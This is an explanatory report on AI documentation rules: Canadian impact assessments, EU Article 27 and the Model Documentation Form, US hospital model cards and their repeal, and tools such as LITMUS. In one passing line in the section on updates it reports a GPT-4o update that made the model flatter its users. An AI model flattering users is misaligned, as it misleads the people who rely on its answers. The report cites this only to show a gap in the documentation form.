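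The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, citing improvements to transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring. Senior officials must now approve assessments. The review focused on the rules and the questions, so it provides little evidence of whether departments answer them accurately. Peer reviewers could check the answers for projects at Levels II to IV. Level I projects get no peer review, and a project may be at that level only because its own team underestimated the risks.

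Enforcement is also mostly internal. Mabkhout, in a legal commentary that uses the directive as its main example, notes that government directives help guide officials' discretion but are not truly legally binding. The 2023 version of the directive allows the Treasury Board to impose consequences on departments that don't comply. A person with a complaint would usually have to challenge the decision itself.

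### When a department has to repeat the assessment

A department completes the form at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system it built. It publishes the second version. After that, it must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

The department chooses the schedule. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people, operate in a fast-changing environment or have a Level III or IV rating. The scope guide is more specific about which changes matter:

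| Requires a new assessment | Does not require one |
|---|---|
| Better or different analytical abilities | Routine maintenance and security patches |
| A different group of people affected | Retraining that doesn't significantly change how the system works |
| Use for a related or different service | Moving the unchanged system to another host |
| Transfer to another department's service | |

This is a better update trigger than California's undefined "substantially modified" because it includes changes in who uses a system and whom it affects. If the export department gave its summarising tool to the benefits department, a new assessment would be due even if the code hadn't changed. Retraining is harder to deal with, because a department has to judge whether the new version of a model works significantly differently, and it may not know there is a new version.

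Carrying out the duties for a level doesn't lower the level. A department that improves its safeguards has to complete a new assessment to get a new score.

### The EU's assessment and the international standard

Article 27 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires a similar document, the fundamental rights impact assessment. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some banks and insurers must complete one before they first use certain high-risk systems. It must describe how they will use the system, how often and for how long, whom it could affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. They then send the results to a national authority.

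The EU assessment has no score, so an organisation can't lower its duties by collecting points, but readers also can't quickly compare two projects. It also allows more reuse, since in similar cases an organisation may rely on an earlier assessment, including one from the system's provider, as long as it updates anything out of date. This saves work when two city councils use the same system for the same purpose. Relying on an earlier assessment would be risky for the export and benefits departments, whose uses look similar only to the supplier.

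Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these high-risk systems to as late as December 2027, so many organisations may not have to complete an assessment yet.

Consumer groups worry that the assessments will become mere paperwork. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, recommends ways to challenge the results and to hold organisations accountable when they ignore their own recommendations. It also recommends funding for public involvement and authorities that check assessments before harm occurs. Canada's form includes questions about consultation, but a department can answer that it consulted nobody, explain why and still go ahead.

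Two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42005 in May 2025 as voluntary guidance for organisations assessing how an AI system could affect individuals and society. It covers when to carry out an assessment, whom to involve and what to record, but unlike Canada's form, it has no points or impact levels. This makes it easier to adapt to a hospital or a bank, but each organisation has to decide for itself how much risk requires a human decision-maker or an outside review.

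### A short card for people who won't read the full report

The Employment Insurance assessment is 20 pages long, and few claimants are likely to read it. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a short visual summary works better than a full report.

The card's designers began with 14 ways of presenting information from earlier research, such as icons, charts and traffic-light colours. Twelve people in three focus groups then sketched cards for a hypothetical system that finds crime hotspots in security camera footage. The final card has three parts. The first gives the system's name, purpose and risk level under EU law, the second covers benefits, risks, safeguards and technical details, and the third explains where to report a problem.

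The main experiment had 235 participants: AI developers, compliance experts, and members of the public chosen to match the US population by age, sex and race. Each wrote an email arguing for or against adopting an AI system, using either the card or a full report. Compliance experts write similar emails to ethics committees as part of their jobs. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. All three groups also preferred the card, especially members of the public.

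This is stronger evidence than the download experiment on Hugging Face, because the researchers tested what people could do with the document. But someone can write a clear, well-organised email that recommends the wrong decision, and a reader with only a card can't check the reasoning behind it. The researchers were also testing their own design. They cite an earlier study in which people found short model cards easier to understand than long ones but trusted the AI slightly less after reading them. That may be a reasonable reaction to seeing less evidence.

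The card also depends on a full assessment, because someone has to identify the risks before anyone can summarise them. Canadian departments could publish a card for applicants and the complete answers for lawyers, journalists and reviewers.

### Generating a list of risks for a named use

Finding the risks is slow, and a team may overlook some. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) presents software that produces a "risk card" from a description of how someone plans to use AI. All five researchers work at IBM.

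LITMUS combines the description with a risk from a list of 24 categories compiled by researchers at MIT to form a claim, such as "unfair discrimination is a risk in a voice-command system for cars". It divides the claim into smaller ones about parts of the use, then searches the web for evidence and estimates whether it supports each one. If it finds support for more than half of them, LITMUS lists the risk as relevant, with links to the sources.

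The researchers tested LITMUS on 200 descriptions based on real AI incidents, rewritten as if the incident had not happened yet. They also used 120 pairs invented by ChatGPT, each matching a use with an irrelevant risk. LITMUS identified 196 of the 200 real risks but wrongly flagged 33 of the 120 irrelevant ones. When they reversed the claim to say that something was *not* a risk, LITMUS identified 177 real risks and wrongly flagged 11 irrelevant ones. They conclude that LITMUS isn't sensitive to the wording, but their results suggest it is, since it missed 4 real risks with the first wording and 23 with the second.

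An ordinary language model, GPT-OSS-120B, did about as well with the first wording and worse with the second. LITMUS had a clearer advantage in its sources. Only a third of the 75 GPT-OSS-120B citations that the researchers checked had the correct title, whereas LITMUS links to documents that its search has found. Those documents can still be poor, because LITMUS doesn't filter them by quality by default.

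Three experts then checked a sample of 50 records, each containing a planned use, a specific risk and a piece of evidence. The table shows how often LITMUS matched the majority of the experts, leaving out the few cases with no majority.

| Question | LITMUS matched the majority | Average agreement between two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Does the risk fit the planned use? | 98.0% | 86.7% |
| Is the evidence relevant to the risk? | 80.9% | 67.3% |
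| Did LITMUS correctly judge whether the evidence supports the risk? | 85.7% | 62.0% |
| Overall | 88.4% | 72.0% |

The 88.4% figure is encouraging, but the experts often disagreed. On the last question, more than half of the majorities were two to one, so a different panel could easily have produced another result. The experts also judged only individual pieces of evidence and did not check whether a complete card included every important risk or would help anyone make a better decision.

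One of the errors concerned Zillow, a property company that closed its home-buying business after its software predicted prices badly. Given an anonymous description of that use, LITMUS found research on accurate price-prediction models and concluded that poor performance was not a relevant risk. The research may well have been correct, but it was about what such models can do in general, and Zillow's problem was how its own model performed in its business.

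Tirupathi and colleagues suggest using LITMUS to gather evidence and the Impact Assessment Card to present it. A Canadian department could similarly use LITMUS to find risks that its team had missed. It would still have to work out how likely and how serious each risk is, because LITMUS estimates neither. It should also be careful with risks that LITMUS rejects, because the software gives the same negative verdict when the evidence contradicts a risk and when it finds too little evidence to judge. A new kind of service could therefore appear safe because nobody has studied it.

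## The US model card requirement for hospital software, and its repeal

The United States made software companies responsible for documenting the predictive tools in hospital software, whereas Canada requires the department that uses a system to assess it. From January 2025, companies that sell certified electronic health record software had to give users a model card for each predictive tool it included, such as an alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). The government published a repeal on 28 October 2026, and the requirement ends on 28 December.

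The requirement came from a rule called HTI-1, after its full title, "Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability". The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), issued the rule in January 2024. It revised the conditions that record software must meet to earn federal certification, including those for "decision support interventions", meaning software that helps clinicians and other staff make decisions (ONC, 2024).

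Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's programmes for sharing health data, so makers of health record software have a strong reason to seek it. The California Department of Justice (2026), citing a federal report from 2022, says that almost every non-federal acute care hospital uses certified software, as do roughly three in four office-based doctors. ONC could affect most American patients by changing the certification conditions for a few companies.

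### Which tools needed a card

HTI-1 covered software that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. This definition applied regardless of a tool's risk or purpose, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023). A tool that predicts missed appointments needed the same card as a sepsis alert.

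The University of California San Francisco found bias in a tool of exactly this kind. Staff used its predictions to double-book appointments, which led them to double-book poor and marginalised patients more often than others. Canada's questionnaire would probably have given such a tool a low score.

Reminders based on a published medical guideline needed only a shorter card. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) lists the card's entries, which include the publication the advice comes from, the developer, the funding source, the release date and whether the reminder uses patient details such as race, language or date of birth.

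The duty applied only to companies with certified software. Under ONC's guidance in *Decision support interventions*, a health record company needed a card for any predictive tool it supplied in a certified product, even if another company had built the tool. But HTI-1 gave a hospital no right to a card if it bought the same tool directly from a maker with no certified software. This gap came from the limits of ONC's programme, since the template suited both purchases equally well.

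### The 31 attributes

The full card had 31 entries, which ONC called "source attributes". The table groups them by purpose and fills in several for an imaginary sepsis alert.

| Purpose | What the company had to report | Entry for the sepsis alert | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the tool | Developer, source of funding, kind of output | Built and funded by the record company; gives a risk score from 0 to 100 | Developer |
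| Define its use | Intended use, patients and users | Prompts nurses to check adults on general wards | Developer, though a hospital may use it differently |
| Warn about limits | Uses to avoid, known risks | Not for children; less reliable for patients with few recent blood tests | Developer, until hospitals find new problems |
| Describe the data | Training data, use of race, sex, age and similar facts | 400,000 stays at three teaching hospitals; uses age and sex but not race | Developer |
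| Explain work on fairness | Steps taken to find and reduce bias | Compared missed cases between racial groups | Developer |
| Report tests | Accuracy and fairness on the developer's data and on outside data | Catches 80% of sepsis cases; false alarms for 10% of other patients | Developer and outside testers |
| Plan maintenance | Monitoring, results on local data, schedule of updates | Developer reviews it yearly; local results not available | Developer for the plan, hospital for the results |

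Much of this resembles the 2019 template by Mitchell and colleagues, including the uses to avoid and the results for different groups. HTI-1 added information that a hospital buying a tool would want, such as who funded it and whether anyone had tested it on data from elsewhere.

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from a health technology association, explains that companies had to describe the attributes on the card in plain language and could put them directly on the screen, behind a further click or on a linked page. A nurse looking at the sepsis score might therefore have had no reason to notice that a card existed.

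According to DHInsights, the proposed version of HTI-1 also required record software to let users write and change the card's attributes and send feedback about a tool. Companies would have had to analyse each tool's risks, reduce them and set up governance, then publish a summary and update it every year. A company that did all this would have had something close to a hazard log, although the public would have seen only the summary.

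### What only the hospital can find out

The imaginary alert shows why a good card from the developer is not enough. Suppose two hospitals each run the alert on 1,000 patients, and the developer's error rates hold exactly at both, but sepsis is five times as common at the first.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts (80% of those patients) | 80 | 16 |
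| False alarms (10% of the other patients) | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 14% |

Nearly half the alerts are right at Hospital A, but only one in seven is right at Hospital B, where nurses may soon start to ignore them. As with OpenAI's classifier for abuse images, the difference comes entirely from how common the target is, so the developer could give both hospitals the same model card with no false entries.

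In practice the error rates would change as well. If doctors on one ward order blood tests later than those in the training data, the alert has less information when it is needed. This is why HTI-1 had separate entries for results on local data, which are the most useful to a particular hospital. But DHInsights notes that companies had to report those results only "if available", and a developer usually cannot produce them without the hospital's records and help, so they were the most likely to be missing.

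Sepsis alerts had caused problems before HTI-1. The California Department of Justice cites a 2021 outside test of a widely used commercial sepsis model and an October 2022 news report that Epic, a major vendor of electronic health records, had overhauled its popular sepsis algorithm after criticism of faulty alarms.

Even the developer's own entries can mislead a reader who does not know what to look for. In 2019 researchers described in *Science* an algorithm that hospitals and insurers across the country used to choose patients for extra care. It used the cost of a patient's healthcare as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to have less access to care and so cost less, which made them look healthier than they were. A card stating that a tool does not use race would reassure many buyers but would not protect against this kind of bias. To detect it, buyers would need to notice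 that the tool predicted cost, or look at the fairness results.

### The Coalition for Health AI's voluntary card

The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, has its own voluntary model card for developers. In 2025 it introduced the card at 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial, according to the California Department of Justice. The coalition surveyed its members in March of that year and received more than 150 responses. About 90% of respondents rated transparency about AI as important, and they particularly supported publishing models' limitations and risks and testing models for bias in real use.

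This is decent evidence that people in the industry want model cards, or at least say they do, but weak evidence that they use them. People who join a coalition for responsible health AI are more likely than others to care about transparency, and almost nobody would say in a survey that it is unimportant. The figure of 36 health systems also doesn't show how many tools had cards or whether any hospital made a different decision because of one.

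Any developer can fill in a voluntary card, even without certified software, which is an advantage over HTI-1. But a developer with poor results can decline to fill one in. A hospital can then refuse to buy from that developer if it has an alternative.

### From the proposal to the final rule

HHS announced a proposed rule, HTI-5, on 22 December 2025, 51 weeks after the deadline for supplying the cards. The proposal mainly aimed to cut the certification programme. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the agency's page on the proposal, listed 34 of the 60 certification criteria for removal and seven for revision. One of the revisions would "fully remove" the model card requirements while keeping a narrower criterion for decision support. The public had until 27 February 2026 to comment, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*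 (2026).

The final rule, which ONC released on 26 October, was much less drastic overall than the proposal. It removes 14 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged. For predictive tools, though, ONC did what it had proposed. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists three deleted duties: to display source attributes, to manage the risks of predictive tools, and to keep reviewing and updating both the attributes and the risk management.

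The model card requirement stays in force until its repeal takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the final rule. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* is consistent with that date, since it tied the decision support change to the final rule's effective date. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's auditors, confirms that the rule generally takes effect on 28 December, with three amendments following on 1 January 2027.

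ONC kept some requirements because of public objections, but not the model card requirement. It had planned to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria, but kept them after most commenters opposed the plan. According to Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investment newsletter that supports the rule, commenters argued that if ONC stopped checking for these features, healthcare providers would have to check for themselves. Small and rural providers would struggle most, they argued, because they have little power to negotiate contracts.

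Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of comments also opposed removing the model cards, but ONC removed them anyway. Gayed defends the distinction, arguing that the federal government should keep checking security, which buyers cannot easily verify, and let the market decide how companies explain their AI. But verifying what data a sepsis model learned from is at least as hard for a rural hospital as verifying encryption, and perhaps harder, because an outside specialist can inspect a security feature in the finished product, while the history of the training data may be recorded only in the developer's files.

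### How much the cards cost

HHS estimates that HTI-5 as a whole will save $1.55 billion. That total covers 14 deleted criteria and six other revisions, some of which concern old technology unrelated to AI, although some coverage has put the figure right beside the model cards. Removing the model card requirement could account for a large or small share of the savings.

The total also sounds more immediate than it is. It is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year for ever, starting in 2027, with future savings discounted at 7% a year:

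present value = annual saving ÷ discount rate = $108.1 million ÷ 0.07 ≈ $1.54 billion

That is close to the headline figure, so all the changes in the rule together are expected to save a little over $100 million a year.

Each company still had to build screens to a federal specification, get them certified, write an entry for every attribute of every predictive tool, and keep all of it current as the software changed. The EHR Association, which represents electronic health record companies, complained early on that there was too little time. Electronic Health Reporter's *Concerns and Uncertainty in the Wake of Sweeping HTI-1 Rule* describes the association's concern that decision support had the earliest deadlines in HTI-1, even after ONC narrowed the requirements. When HTI-5 came out, the EHR Association (2026) welcomed several of its changes but did not mention model cards.

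### ONC's reasons and California's replies

On the last day for comments, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent HHS a letter opposing the repeal. He responded one by one to the reasons ONC had given in its proposal. ONC repeated several of those reasons in the final rule.

ONC mainly argued that the cards did not work. It wrote that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use them, and that there was "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed an attribute. It also knew of no published research showing that the attributes had helped healthcare organisations evaluate or use AI. The final rule says that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care.

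Bonta replied that providers had told California's investigators that they needed clear information from software companies. The state had begun asking hospitals about racial bias in their software in August 2022. Many hospitals relied on the supplier's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and they generally knew little about how it worked because the supplier treated important details as proprietary. Some had removed race from their data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias.

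These findings support the case for disclosure, but they do not show that HTI-1's disclosure requirement worked. The inquiry began more than two years before companies had to supply the cards, and the letter does not specify which answers came later. It also does not name a hospital that rejected a tool, or used one differently, because of a card. Bonta partly concedes this by arguing that ONC should revise the cards if providers find them difficult. The letter also mentions a healthcare AI company that settled with Texas over false claims about its products, and compulsory cards can contain false claims too.

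ONC's next argument was about fairness between companies. Health record companies had called it "unacceptable" that other technology firms could sell similar AI to hospitals without the same oversight. The complaint is reasonable, because the same sepsis alert needed a card from one seller and not from another. Bonta called ONC's solution a "lowest common denominator" approach. ONC has no general power over AI companies outside its programme, so it could equalise the rules only by relaxing them. But treating sellers equally does little to help hospitals if no seller has to disclose anything.

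ONC also told reporters that the requirement applied to relatively few developers, according to Gayed. But those developers' products are in nearly every hospital, so their small number is a weaker argument against keeping the cards than it seems. With so few developers covered, the industry's total costs were also probably limited.

The final rule also says that compliance was discouraging investment. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) predicts that a cheaper certification programme will attract more competitors and give providers more choice. That may well happen, but hospitals need comparable information more when they have more products to choose from. Without a common card, a hospital choosing between six sepsis alerts will have to get that information from each seller separately.

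Finally, ONC argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. The FDA reviews some AI tools as medical devices and can approve planned changes to them in advance. But Nonalgorithmic points out that many tools inside health records are not subject to this review.

The discrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision support tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. HTI-1's entries on inputs supplied much of this information. From 28 December, a hospital will still have to try to find out whether its sepsis alert uses race, but the company that built the alert will no longer have to disclose it. This is the best argument in California's letter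 because it does not depend on whether clinicians read the cards.

### Why so few people may have opened the cards

Use may have been low because the template was bad, because it was aimed at the wrong readers, or because it had too little time. ONC's evidence does not distinguish between these explanations.

It does make the first explanation believable for clinicians. A nurse with a possible sepsis case has to decide within minutes whether to call a doctor. Knowing how the developer selected its training data doesn't help with that decision, but a short warning might, such as "less reliable for patients with few recent blood tests". HTI-1 made companies put both in the same 31-entry card and allowed them to place the card behind a link.

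But a hospital does not decide at the bedside whether to buy a sepsis alert. Some commenters told ONC that the cards' real readers were the committees responsible for purchasing, safety and governance, according to Nonalgorithmic. If that is right, few people would open the cards even if they worked as intended. For example, if a hospital has 2,000 clinicians and a ten-person AI committee, and only the committee reads the card, just 0.5% of the possible readers have opened it, but it may still have influenced a decision that affects every patient.

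ONC's statement about evidence mentioned administrators as well as clinicians, so it had considered other readers. But it claimed that there was no *public* evidence of use. Software companies and hospitals would normally keep counts of who opened a card in their private records, and a committee might read a copy that the seller had emailed, which the record software would not log. ONC could have required companies to report how often users opened the cards before concluding that users were not opening them.

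The lack of research is even less informative because the cards had been compulsory for so short a time. When ONC published its proposal, they had been compulsory for less than a year, so researchers would hardly have had time to collect data on hospitals' decisions before and after the requirement, let alone publish. By the final rule, they had been compulsory for almost 22 months, which is long enough for a first study but not for a confident conclusion about purchases that a hospital may make once in several years.

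The wrong-reader explanation therefore seems the most likely of the three, but it is not proven, and nobody has shown that purchasing committees used the cards well. The with-and-without experiment suggested for Hugging Face's cards could be run on these committees too. It could also show which of the 31 entries mattered.

The final rule removed the requirement to provide the information as well as the requirement to show it to clinicians on screen. Given what it knew, ONC could have dropped only the screens and still required companies to give hospitals the same information before purchase and after each major update. Companies would have saved the cost of building and maintaining the displays, and hospital committees would have kept the document.

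### What hospitals have to ask for now

A hospital can still get all 31 attributes by requiring them in its contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. The contracts would have to cover updates as well as the original sale. HTI-1's list remains a good starting point because companies have already filled it in for their existing tools.

Large hospitals will probably cope with the repeal. *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* (Yesil, 2026), a short article by a physician, reports that Epic has promised to keep providing its documentation. Smaller developers have made no such general promise, and small hospitals may lack both the bargaining power to demand a model card and the staff to assess one. Large hospitals could help them by publishing the terms they negotiate.

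Hospitals also have to monitor the tools themselves, though they largely had to do this already for local results. A recent Medicare pilot, which uses AI to help decide in advance whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments, shows what such monitoring can reveal. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%. The clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not. The public knows this only because the government kept records and a campaign group sued to get them. A hospital that records how often its nurses override the sepsis alert, and how often they turn out to be right, would have the local results that usually had to be left blank on HTI-1's card.

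## The EU's Model Documentation Form: one form for three audiences

The European Union began enforcing a broader rule in the same year that the United States repealed its model card requirement for hospital software. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act covers general-purpose models, regardless of which products use them. Any developer that has put a new model on the EU market since 2 August 2025, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2, must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to do the same.

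Article 53 of the Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation ready for national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that regulates these models. Developers must also inform "downstream providers", the companies that build the models into their own AI systems. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

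The Model Documentation Form is an optional way to meet both duties. It is part of the Code of Practice for these models, which 13 independent experts wrote with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The form first appeared in March 2025, in the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the final version followed in July. Companies that sign the transparency chapter must document everything on the form but may use a different layout, according to Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

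### Who sees which entries

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has eight parts. Each entry has three boxes, for the AI Office, national authorities and downstream firms, and a cross marks each audience that may see the entry. The table summarises these crosses.

| Part | AI Office | National authorities | Firms building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information | Names, release dates, any earlier model it was built from, proof that a copy is genuine | The same | The same, without the proof |
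| Model properties | Architecture, design choices, input and output limits, number of parameters | Architecture, design choices, a size range | Architecture, input and output limits, a size range |
| Distribution and licences | Every EU sales channel, licence, extra assets such as code | Sales channels and licence | The channels open to them, type of licence, extra assets |
| Use | Intended or banned uses, suitable kinds of system | The same | The same, plus integration instructions and required hardware and software |
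| Training process | Main stages and reasons for key choices | The same | Nothing |
| Data | Types, sources, selection, amount, cleaning, checks for illegal content and bias | The same, with a rougher amount | Types, sources and cleaning |
| Computing power | Training time and number of operations | Ranges or rough figures | Nothing |
| Energy | Energy used in training, computation needed to run the model | The same | Nothing |

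Some facts therefore appear at two levels of precision. If training took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, the AI Office can see that figure, a national authority can see only "10²⁵", and a downstream firm sees neither.

The form is a good answer to the complaint that no single document suits every reader, because the developer gathers each fact once and the crosses determine who gets it. But the crosses follow readers' legal roles more closely than their practical needs. A company building hospital software would want to know how much of the training data concerned healthcare and what the developer did to reduce bias, yet both entries are for regulators only. Under HTI-1, American hospitals could see similar information about the predictive tools in their record software.

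The form also has no field for test results, known limitations or error rates for different groups of people. This is surprising because Article 53 includes "the results of its evaluation" in the technical documentation. The "intended uses" field is as vague as the one on a model card, and its suggested answers range from translation to customer support.

### What firms get automatically, and what the public gets

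Downstream firms should receive the entries meant for them without having to ask. They can also request any other information they need to understand the model's abilities and limits or to comply with the Act, and the developer normally has 14 days to reply. A hospital software company could request the missing test results, although the developer may protect trade secrets.

Regulators get the entries meant for them only on request. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, and may ask only for items strictly necessary for its work. National authorities must go through the AI Office, as they might when checking a hiring product whose maker bought the underlying model from someone else.

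The form has no box for the public. Oliver and Bommasani require signatories to publish contact details for requests and encourage them to "consider" publishing the documentation. A developer can therefore publish all of it, a summary or nothing, as *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) points out. The form also leaves out a hospital that buys finished software, because the hospital is not integrating the model into a system of its own. It depends on its supplier to pass the information on.

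The Act does require every developer to publish a summary of its training data, on a separate template, so outsiders can check these summaries. AI Accountability Lab's *Updates from Providers!* (2026) describes how developers responded when researchers sent them assessments of several summaries. The Swiss AI Initiative, which makes the open model Apertus, wanted to use the assessment to improve its summary. Hugging Face pointed out ambiguities in the template, and the researchers are refining their method as a result. Nobody outside the AI Office can check a form that a developer keeps in its files.

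Outsiders can still reuse the form's questions without the developers' answers. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, turned the items meant for the AI Office into a checklist of what developers should disclose to everyone.

### Updates, old versions and families of models

A signatory must update its documentation when the recorded information changes in a relevant way, including when it releases a new version of the model. The form has spaces for a date and a version number, and the developer must keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model reaches the market. This improves on system cards that change after publication. If a hospital product harms someone in 2030, investigators could check what the developer told the product's maker in 2027.

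Oliver and Bommasani do not define a "relevant" change or set a deadline for recording it. The update trigger can work only for information that the form contains, and the form has no field for a model's behaviour. A company might therefore reasonably conclude that the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users changed nothing on the form.

One form can cover several related models. Its "model name" entry includes the collection's name and a list of the public versions covered. The Swiss AI Initiative (2026) similarly used the training-data template to describe a family of four Apertus 1.5 models in one document. Grouping models saves a lot of copying when they share their data and design, but entries such as size and computing power would need a separate figure for each model.

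The Commission also interprets "the same model" broadly. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), when the original developer trains its own model further, the result always counts as a later stage of the same model. A new product name therefore doesn't necessarily require a new form. Without inside knowledge of how the developer trained GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, a customer can't tell whether these are three models or three versions of one.

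### A firm that fine-tunes another company's model

The rules are different when someone else modifies a model. The legal test is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk, judged case by case, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025). In practice, the Commission treats a firm as the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

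Suppose a company that sells hiring software licenses a model with 70 billion parameters, whose developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. A common approximation for the computation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The original training took about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴. The company considers two plans.

| | Plan 1: teach the model to rank applicants | Plan 2: retrain it in several European languages |
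|---|---|---|
| New training data | 200 million tokens | 6 trillion tokens |
| Computation | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ operations | 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations |
| Share of the original | About 0.001% | 40% |
| New provider of a model? | No | Yes |

Under Plan 2, the company has to document only its own modification. It would enter the original model's name and version under "model dependencies", then describe the extra training, the 6 trillion new tokens and the extra computation. It could leave documentation of the original training data to the original developer. This sensible division of labour resembles the chain of FactSheets that IBM's researchers proposed in 2018.

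Under Plan 1, the company doesn't need to complete the form. A Commission spokesperson justified this to The Stack by saying that many European businesses only modify existing models and that small changes should not bring heavy obligations. That is fair to small businesses, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. If the 200 million tokens came from biased past hiring decisions, the model could learn to reject women, and the original developer's form would not mention it. The company should record its data and test the modified model, even though the rules for models don't require it.

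The company may also have trouble telling whether it is over the threshold, because the form does not mark the computing figures for downstream firms. It can ask the developer. If it can't get or estimate the figure, it can compare its own computation with the fallback figures listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, which are a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for the most powerful models. Plan 1 is far below even the lower of these, but a company with a borderline case would need the developer's figure.

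### Why powerful models need a separate safety report

The Act has extra rules for models with "systemic risk", meaning the potential for large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations.

Signatories with such a model send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before release. The report describes the model's design, the company's assessment of each systemic risk and any available reports from outside evaluators, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to the Code. It must also justify the decision that the remaining risks are acceptable.

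The rule for updating the safety report is better suited to safety than the rule for updating the form. The company must revise the report when it has reason to believe that the report's justification no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident or a major change in how people use the model. A jailbreak that defeats the model's safeguards might require a revised report even if every entry on the Model Documentation Form is still correct.

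The form can't replace this report because it has no place for threats, safeguards or the reasoning behind a release. The report is closer to a system card, but the full version goes to the AI Office, and the company has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. California's law, by contrast, requires large developers to publish a summary with each new frontier model.

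### The technical file for a high-risk system

The hiring company must also compile a technical file about its finished product, because the Act requires one from the provider of any high-risk system, and software that ranks job applicants is high-risk. The file covers matters such as the product's purpose and accuracy, how people will oversee it and how the provider manages risks. *TechOps* (2025) offers separate templates for the data, the model and the application, which suggests how much of the file lies outside the model.

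The hiring company could copy the original model's architecture and data sources from the developer's form into its own file. But the developer doesn't know how the ranking works, which applicants it disadvantages or whether a recruiter reads the rejected applications. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the maker of a model and the maker of a system can be different companies, each with its own legal obligations.

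| | Model Documentation Form | Safety and Security Model Report | Technical file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes | Any general-purpose model | Systemic risks of a very powerful model | A finished high-risk system |
| Written by | The model's developer | The model's developer | The system's provider |
| Updated when | Recorded facts change | The case for accepting the risks weakens | The system or its documentation changes |
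| Duties apply | Since August 2025 for new models | Since August 2025 for new models | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

The original deadline for many high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but the EU published amendments on 24 July that took effect three days later, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. Systems used in areas such as employment, education and migration now have until 2 December 2027. Systems built into products that the EU already regulates have until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The delay also covers the fundamental rights impact assessment.

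The hiring company can already demand information about the model, but it doesn't yet have to compile the file for which it most needs that information. Waiting until December 2027 to ask would be unwise, because the version of the model it started with may no longer be on sale by then, and a developer that has moved on to newer models will probably be slower to answer questions about it.

### Who signed, and whether anyone has published a form

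Most of the leading Western developers have signed the Code. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories in August 2025. A later list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21 names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. The Commission says new signatures can take time to appear, but this doesn't explain why the later list is shorter.

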